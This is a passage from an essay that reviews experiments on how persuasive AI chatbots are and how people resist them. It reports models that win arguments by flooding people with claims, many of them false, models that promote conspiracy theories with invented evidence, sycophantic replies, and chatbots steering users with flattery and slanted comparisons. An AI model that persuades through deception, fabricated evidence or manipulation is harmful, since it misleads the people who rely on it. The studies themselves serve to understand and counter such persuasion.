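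A 20-point shift in choices between two identical squares is a poor guide to how far a chatbot could move someone's vote or choice of pension. A conversation allows countless possible replies, and it may not be clear for weeks whether they have changed the listener's mind. The listener also has existing opinions, can look things up, and can leave. The results should carry over better to apps that also hand out rewards, such as games that time prizes or shopping apps that time discounts. Users of these apps can still quit, though, whereas the volunteers had agreed to make 100 choices.

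Researchers can still use Dezfouli and colleagues' method with language. The Zurich team's contest between 16 replies was a simple version of it, since the system tried its arguments on a simulated audience before showing one to a person. An adversary trained against the wrong kind of player got only 55% to 58% of choices, and a chatbot trained to persuade simulated people might similarly learn arguments that work only on them. Companies with records of millions of real conversations would have less of this problem, because they could check their simulations against actual customers.

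A system that supplies the evidence as well as the argument is closer to the adversary's position. *The Illusion of Choice* describes an experiment on an AI system that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted misleading sources among the documents and told the system to reframe what it found. When people relied on it for a decision with a known correct answer, their accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. When AI agents used the system in place of people, their accuracy fell by up to 28 points. As with the one-sided laptop list, people could make these errors without any cognitive bias.

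None of these experiments makes the comparison that premise 4 is about, between a machine and a human with the same goal and powers. Sabour and colleagues could have given a human adviser the same 100-point target and personality scores as GPT-4o. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-4o was unusually manipulative or whether people asked to judge unfamiliar products will follow almost any confident adviser. In the two-square game, which comes closest to a contest between machine learning and human ingenuity, the two performed equally well.

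## What makes AI conversation persuasive

A fair test of premise 4 of the exploitability argument needs skilled human persuaders who have the same goal as the AI and good reason to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and the AI won clearly. If chatbots persuade by exploiting biases, their success also supports premise 3, but if they just supply more good reasons than a human can, premise 4 could be true without any manipulation.

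### A contest with champion debaters

In the main experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

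The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. Another group came from a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed at persuasion. A third group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

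| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament (87) | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

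For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they became only about one point more persuasive, and that gain could have been chance.

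Earlier evidence was less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference between AI and human persuaders. But results varied widely across studies, so the average is a poor predictor of how persuasive a strong model can be with good instructions and no length limit.

### The AI at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to about 51 words. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it daily to bring each model's final average to about 51.

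The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7.

So the AI had no special technique that made its short messages better than a champion debater's. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The AI's advantage is still real, because a company that deploys a chatbot has no reason to slow it down.

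The contest supports premise 4 for typed conversations between strangers. The canvassers might do better in person, and the debaters might do better if they could paste in prepared text, which the researchers had prevented. People may also respond differently to someone they know and trust.

### Pennies for charity

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to give money away, because people can change their opinion on a survey without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and decided how much of the pound to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years.

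On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI's effect was over three times as large, but the difference was less than 15p per person. Across the 1,528 people in the AI group, the increase over the control group came to about £325. The AI mostly persuaded people to give more of the pound. The share who gave anything was only six percentage points higher than with the canvassers.

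The experiment is good evidence that the AI's influence extends to behaviour, but weak evidence about larger sums. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much easier decision than giving about £36.50, the average per donor in the firm's ordinary work for the charity, which had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much those people gave.

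The effects on political opinions also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the positions again, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Facts against other strategies

The AI in the political contest had instructions to supply facts and evidence, because earlier research had found that this worked best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic version just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use a particular strategy:

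- supplying information, meaning facts and evidence
- storytelling
- moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values
- deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them

Information moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instructions. This is only indirect evidence about biases, because telling a story or appealing to someone's values differs from exploiting anchoring or a decoy. The strategies might also work better when a human uses them.

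The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. Across all the experimental conditions, which also differed in the model and its training, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Among models trained by commercial developers, it explained 75%.

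These percentages describe differences between the average effects of whole conditions. They do not mean that facts account for 44% of what changes a person's mind. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not numbers of claims, and a model told to use facts may also change its tone and organization.

Another of their results suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The second model must also have been selecting for something else, unless each extra claim added far more than 0.3 points.

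Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently after its initial training. A small open-source model that used the reply-selection method did about as well as the older GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't necessarily need the largest model.

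### Targeting and conversation

Personalization made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave some models people's initial opinions and their written reasons for them, and in some cases their age, gender and politics as well. They also trained models on such information. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The gain should have been much larger if chatbots persuaded by finding each person's weak points.

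Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from conversation. They had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. One group read a single generic message, and a second read one written for someone with their characteristics and beliefs. A third argued with the model for six turns, and a fourth had a "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change their minds.

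Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither targeting nor conversation did much better than the generic message, although the experiments could have detected a difference of about two points. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

In the 2025 experiments in Britain, however, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The number of arguments may explain why these results differ from those of Argyle and colleagues, who checked that their approaches all made much the same core arguments, except for the interview, which offered no new information. If conversation helps mainly by letting the AI present more facts, it should make little difference when the arguments stay the same. The conversations in their study also lasted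 a few minutes at most.

The results on personalization are evidence against the idea that AI finds a different weakness in each person. They are weaker evidence on whether AI exploits weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, because a persuader could do that by giving everyone the same message.

### Voters and a chatbot without facts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards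 Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

The researchers also classified the chatbots' statements into 27 strategies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less persuasive. This correlation may not mean that facts persuade, since a chatbot may offer more facts to people who are already receptive. A referee raised this objection to an earlier version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), according to the published reviews.

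The Canadian and Polish experiments included a better test, in which researchers told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. Scientific American reports that these chatbots were less persuasive. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot that argued for him, but by only 2.5 points after a conversation with the version told to avoid facts. The instruction made no significant difference to voting intentions for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or for either Polish candidate. Removing facts therefore seems to make a chatbot less persuasive, but how much depends on the candidate and on what the researchers measure.

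### More claims, and more false ones

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as more accurate than not, using an AI fact-checker they had validated against professionals. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

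The number of inaccurate claims rose more than their share did, because the model also made more claims overall. It made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. At those rates, a listener would hear at least 15 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims, instead of at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones.

The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalization would move opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

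The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, told Science News. When the British researchers told one model to invent evidence, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about whether falsehoods persuade.

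### Many facts as a rule of thumb

These experiments suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying evidence. Chatbots told to use facts were more persuasive than those given other strategies, and those told to avoid facts tended to do worse. The AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had room for fewer claims, and information about the listener made it little more persuasive. On this encouraging reading, the AI resembles a very well-informed advocate, and people change their minds because they have learned something relevant.

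But people in the contest had little chance to check what they heard. The AI made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. Someone who can't check that many claims might instead take their number as a sign that the case is strong. Until recently, this would have been a sensible heuristic, since a person who can produce dozens of facts on a subject has usually studied it. But a language model can produce dozens of facts for almost any position, including weak ones.

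Several findings from the contest fit this suspicion. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, whereas the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

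This evidence doesn't prove that people were counting claims. Someone who reads every claim carefully and believes it will also fail to notice the false ones and find them as persuasive as the true ones. Taking a stranger's factual statements at face value is also a heuristic, but unlike counting, it depends on what the statements say.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish between three explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. Or listeners might be responding to the number of claims itself. The small effect of personalization counts somewhat against the second explanation, because a model given information about the listener should be able to pick the right argument. But current models may be bad at matching arguments to listeners.

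According to the elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory in psychology, people who think hard about an argument stay persuaded longer than people who rely on cues. If the AI had persuaded people mainly by overwhelming them, its influence should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did. But about 14% of the AI's effect remained after several months, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders'. The human figure is too uncertain to settle the matter, but the comparison doesn't support the counting explanation.

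### What happens when the model may lie

If people can recognise good evidence, an AI should be more persuasive when it argues for something true than for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and rated how likely it was to be true. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The researchers' fact-checking system classed 91% of the theories as false.

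In the first two experiments, the model had permission to lie. In the third, it was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and, in brackets, the share of the model's claims that were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, could lie | +13.6 (26.5%) | −12.1 (11.8%) |
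| Standard, could lie | +11.9 (22.8%) | −12.9 (4.5%) |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 (5.9%) | −11.0 (4.0%) |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at promoting false theories as at refuting them. People also thought the chatbot promoting a theory made better arguments and gave them more new information than the one refuting it. But truth had some advantages. With the first version, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

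The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models at the time, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief by 23 points and Gemini by 16.

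Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by no more than about nine points with any model. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe.

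Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote the theories by more than half and barely affected its power to refute them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the drop in its power to promote. In the remaining conversations, its arguments were about 64% as effective as when it could lie. By these figures, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop.

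This result is hard to explain if people only count claims. The conversations contained almost as many relevant claims with the accuracy instruction (12.0 on average) as without it (12.6), yet the model was much less persuasive with the instruction when it promoted a theory. The content of the claims must have mattered, perhaps because the best arguments for a false theory are usually invented. The comparison is imperfect because the averages combine conversations for and against the theories, and the two versions of the model talked to separately recruited groups.

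Accurate claims can still mislead. Even when GPT-4o said only true things, it could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, like the assistant that listed only the laptop's merits. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. Across the first three experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points.

The researchers then corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This result also fits both readings. People may have weighed the corrections, or they may have responded to another long list of facts, this time against the theory.

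### Weighing claims or counting them

The two readings make different predictions about experiments that change one feature of a conversation at a time.

| Change to the conversation | If people weigh each claim | If people count claims |
|---|---|---|
| Add true but irrelevant facts | No more persuasion | More persuasion |
| Keep only the strongest few claims | Most of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears |
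| Give people time and a search engine | Only false or misleading claims lose force | A long list loses force even if it is accurate |

An experiment could test the first prediction. Suppose a chatbot argues for a new railway line. One group reads five facts relevant to whether to build it, such as its cost and the expected number of passengers. Another reads the same five plus 20 true but irrelevant facts, such as the width of the track and the year the company was founded. A third reads 25 relevant facts. The chatbot would add ordinary conversation to the five-fact version so that all three groups read the same number of words.

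If the second group moves no further than the first, people are ignoring the padding, so the number of facts is not a cue. If it moves as far as the third, people are responding only to the number of facts. A result in between would measure how much of the effect comes from the number of facts and how much from their content. As with the wheel of fortune, extra movement in the second group would be a cognitive bias, provided people understood that the added facts were irrelevant and did not take the chatbot's mention of them as a hint that they mattered.

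According to the elaboration likelihood model, the answer should depend on the topic. People may judge the quality of each fact about a railway that would run past their house, but be swayed by the sheer number of facts about one 300 miles away. Researchers would need to run the experiment on both kinds of topic.

If people mostly judge claims on their merits, making AI systems accurate and balanced should remove much of the danger, because people would be responding to a fair account of the evidence. But if people are swayed mostly by the number of claims, an accurate system could still have undue influence by producing long replies quickly, and limiting their length might help more than fact-checking them.

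## How people check and learn to resist persuaders

Premise 5 of the exploitability argument is that people and institutions will not adapt enough to blunt AI persuasion. For people, this depends partly on what they do with a message before they accept it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance, which is distinct from distrust, to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide while watching everyone nearby, mostly without noticing it.

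### What listeners check

One way to check a claim is to judge its plausibility. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so a listener can notice with little extra effort when the claim conflicts with them. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years, so you must give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy. Because this check uses only the few beliefs that the sentence brings to mind, it can miss a false claim about a subject the listener knows little about.

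Listeners also judge whether a source is competent and well-meaning. You might trust Joan's opinion of Japanese prints, but trust it less when she is selling one. By the age of three, children prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind. But people are bad at telling from behaviour whether someone, even a three-year-old, is lying, and training doesn't make them good at it.

Finally, listeners weigh arguments. For example, if Barbara thinks her friend Steve has a new girlfriend and Andy doubts it, she might mention that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can then judge for himself how well this supports her conclusion. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who co-wrote the 2010 article, told ProSocial World (2018) that people can recognise a good argument even from someone they don't trust. Vigilance therefore lets persuaders with good arguments change people's minds,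 as well as helping people resist persuasion.

Mercier reviews the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and concludes that these mechanisms work well. In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, his online summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he writes that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion "fail miserably". According to Mindscape's *Hugo Mercier on Reasoning and Skepticism* (2023), he thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting claims that don't fit their views than by believing radical ones.

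The chatbots in the last section moved political opinions by about 13 points out of 100, which seems to conflict with this. But Mercier expects people to change their minds when they hear good reasons, and a chatbot, unlike a poster, can answer objections and keep supplying reasons. It would count against his view if people accepted bad reasons as readily as good ones. The conspiracy experiments come close to showing this. A chatbot that was free to lie promoted false theories about as well as it refuted them, although corrections afterwards reversed the effect.

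### Why communication has not collapsed

Mercier and Sperber also argue from evolution that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. They told ProSocial World that people would evolve to stop listening to reasons if listeners were "more often manipulated than enlightened". People do listen, so listening must have benefited them, which suggests that they have some way of limiting how often others mislead them.

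Suppose a listener gains 1 unit from believing a true message and loses 3 from believing a false one. Listening is then worthwhile as long as fewer than a quarter of messages are false. This condition applies only to the average across all messages, so a listener could lose on every sales pitch and still gain overall from talking to family and neighbours. The argument is therefore consistent with particular persuaders exploiting people badly, as long as such persuaders are a small part of what people hear. Humans have also had no time to evolve in response to chatbots.

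The philosopher Kourken Michaelian attributes the reliability of communication mostly to the honesty of speakers, partly because research on lie detection suggests that listeners are poor at catching liars. In another article, he argues that people neither have nor need an effective capacity for vigilance towards what others tell them. Sperber and colleagues accept that most communication is honest, but they think this is partly because listeners are vigilant, so lying benefits speakers less often.

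If listeners' own checks are mainly what protects people from being misled, they keep some of that protection whoever is talking, including a chatbot. But if people are protected mainly because speakers tend to be honest, their safety with a chatbot depends on the intentions of whoever runs it.

### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine's 2014 truth-default theory is closer to Michaelian's view. Levine holds that people normally believe what others tell them, without considering that it might be false, until something makes them suspicious. Triggers include an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, an incoherent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else.

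Believing by default can be a good policy. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. If nine statements in ten are honest, someone who judges each one this well will be right about 60% of the time:

0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.47 ≈ 0.60

If nine statements in ten are true, someone who believes everything will be right 90% of the time. If nine in ten are lies, that person will be right only 10% of the time, and someone who judges each statement will be right about 48% of the time. Believing by default is another rule that works in ordinary conditions and fails when someone else controls what a person hears.

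Psychologists disagree about how automatically people accept claims. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a claim first and examine it afterwards.

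Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a monishna is. Other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise grounds for suspicion if they were not already monitoring what they were told. The same question applies to Levine's triggers, so his theory seems to need at least a low level of vigilance.

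Susceptibility to repetition is a clearer weakness. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. In a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, repetition had this effect even on false statements that contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take ease as a sign of truth. Ease is often a reasonable cue, but anyone can produce it by repeating a claim.

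### Checks that evolved for human speakers

Few of Levine's triggers apply to a typed conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot has no demeanor to judge, users can't see its operator's motives, and it writes coherently about almost anything. The remaining triggers are conflicts with what the user already knows and warnings from other people.

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) argues that Mercier's confidence in people's vigilance does not apply when the speaker is a machine. A person who speaks fluently and confidently risks their reputation if they are wrong, so fluency and confidence are some evidence of reliability. A language model learns to produce both because readers like them, whether or not its answer is correct. Citations help less than they seem to, because a fabricated reference looks just like a real one. In *Plausibility as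 Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbots' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

Kubsch's argument is theoretical, and the contrast with human speakers is less complete than he suggests, because companies also lose business if their chatbots become known for misleading people. But a chatbot can get that reputation only if someone discovers its errors. Kubsch cites research in which people preferred a confident source until they learned it had made a mistake.

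*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that a friendly manner might also lower people's guard. The best evidence against this comes from *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 616 British adults, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. In almost every conversation the model was sycophantic, meaning that it went out of its way to avoid really challenging the user. Sycophancy affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. However, the researchers had few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

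### AI labels and warnings about bias

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points out of 100 on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a similar result for conversations, which reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI.

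Labels may even make people easier for an AI to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies, which always opposed the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Pilot studies suggested that this is because people think an AI's position is fixed, or that it has no real opinion, so they see little point in trying to change it.

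Most people don't care deeply about these topics, and they might argue more with an AI about their politics. Still, a listener can't judge from the label "an AI wrote this" whether the source is competent and has good intentions, which are Sperber and colleagues' two questions about a source. Some people may even take the label as a sign of neutrality.

A warning about the source's political bias does more to help people resist persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds.

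Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. A second group read a stronger version, which also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The table shows how much agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement |
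|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Mild warning of opposing-party bias | 0.93 |
| Strong warning of opposing-party bias | 0.86 |

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A fourth group read only that AI models can be biased, with no direction specified, and that AI companies try to correct this. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this message did, so people evidently responded to the idea that the source was against them, not just to the mention of bias.

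People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more but were not more dismissive. Together with Tomaino's results, this suggests that arguing back helps people resist persuasion. But neither study assigned people to argue, so they may have argued because they already found the case unconvincing.

Warned participants were still persuaded nearly three-quarters as much as those who weren't warned. The warning also made them resist what the researchers regarded as the truth. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned Republican, and Republicans read that it leaned Democratic. At most one of these warnings could be true, yet their effects did not differ significantly. Anyone who wants people to ignore a chatbot could use the same method, including someone whose claims the chatbot might correct.

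### Learning the tactics

Most people learn to resist some persuasion tactics without any official warning. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright explained this in 1994 with their persuasion knowledge model. Over a lifetime, people learn how persuaders work from their own purchases, friends and public discussion of advertising. Once they recognise something as a tactic, they interpret it differently. A customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she realises that he says the same to everyone who tries on a coat. She then sees the compliment as a sales tactic and stops treating it as evidence about the coat.

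On this model, people should become harder to persuade as they learn how chatbots do it. But the customer learned by watching the assistant flatter other people, and conversations with chatbots are usually private. Recognising a tactic also may not be enough to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering their consumer choices still often picked the option it promoted.

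Inoculation is meant to speed up this learning by warning people about a manipulative technique and showing them a weak example before they meet it. William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and reasoned that nobody had practice defending them. Some participants read arguments in favour of the belief, while others read a few weak objections with answers. When everyone later read a stronger attack, the people who had already read objections held on to the belief better, even if the attack used different objections.

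McGuire protected one belief at a time, but later researchers have mostly taught people about manipulation techniques, since nobody can predict every false claim. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made 90-second videos about five techniques, including scapegoating and false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. In controlled experiments, people who watched the videos became better at recognising the techniques. The researchers also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked viewers one test question within a day. Among the more than 22,000 people tested, those who had seen an advertisement recognised the technique about five percentage points more often than those who had not.

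Inoculation and similar warnings have moderate effects in experiments. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains that found an average effect of roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average inoculated person would resist persuasion better than about 65% of people who had no inoculation.

The benefit also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that the effect of *Bad News*, a game in which players pose as producers of misinformation, lasted at least three months if the researchers kept testing people, but declined within two months if they didn't. In later experiments, texts and videos worked for about a month and games wore off sooner, largely because people forgot the lesson, though reminders helped.

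Inoculating people against dubious rhetoric might not protect them much from the chatbots in the last section, which persuaded people mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims. Learning to recognise scapegoating doesn't help someone tell which of 37 statistics is false.

### Distrust and discrimination

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham raised a more basic criticism in 2023. People who have played an inoculation game rate fake news as less reliable, but they would also do so if the game had simply made them distrust all news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on *Bad News* and another game, *Go Viral!*, and found that players had not become better at telling true news from false, only more likely to call any item false.

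Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people make yes-or-no judgments, separates the two effects. Kubsch uses its terms for vigilance: sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much it takes for them to accept a claim. A standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

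where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 0.5 for 69% and about −0.5 for 31%.

Suppose a reader accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones. The table compares two courses she might take, one that makes her more distrustful and one that makes her better at telling true claims from false ones.

| | Before | After the course in distrust | After the course in discrimination |
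|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| False claims accepted | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Correct out of 1,000 if 100 are false | 806 | 690 | 825 |
| Correct out of 1,000 if 500 are false | 670 | 690 | 765 |

Both courses would get the same excellent result on a test that used only false claims. But if only 100 of 1,000 claims are false, someone who takes the course in distrust rejects 19 more false claims and 135 more true ones than she would have without it. The course helps slightly if half of the claims are false and would help a great deal if most were, so distrust, like trust, suits some environments and not others.

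Distrust could also send people to the wrong adviser. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other humans turn to AI because they think it is more competent or neutral. People who trust more may also be better at judging whom to trust. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, cites experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were the best at this. One explanation is that people learn whom to trust by trusting others and sometimes getting hurt.

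More recent evidence is more favorable to inoculation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improves discrimination without causing general distrust. This doesn't contradict the reanalysis of the two games, because an average over many kinds of inoculation can be positive even if some kinds fail. They also cite five studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation. People became better at identifying the tactic, but they got better at telling true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

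### Warnings during the conversation

A lesson can fade before people need it, so some researchers have built tools that step in during chatbot conversations. AI Watchdog is an animated dog that appears beside the conversation and barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative message. In an experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages were supposed to contain manipulation, such as flattery, a false claim to personal memories or a slanted comparison of two hotels.

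Poonsiriwong and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 30 and counted how often people did what the chatbot was steering them towards.

| Protection | Followed the manipulative steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |
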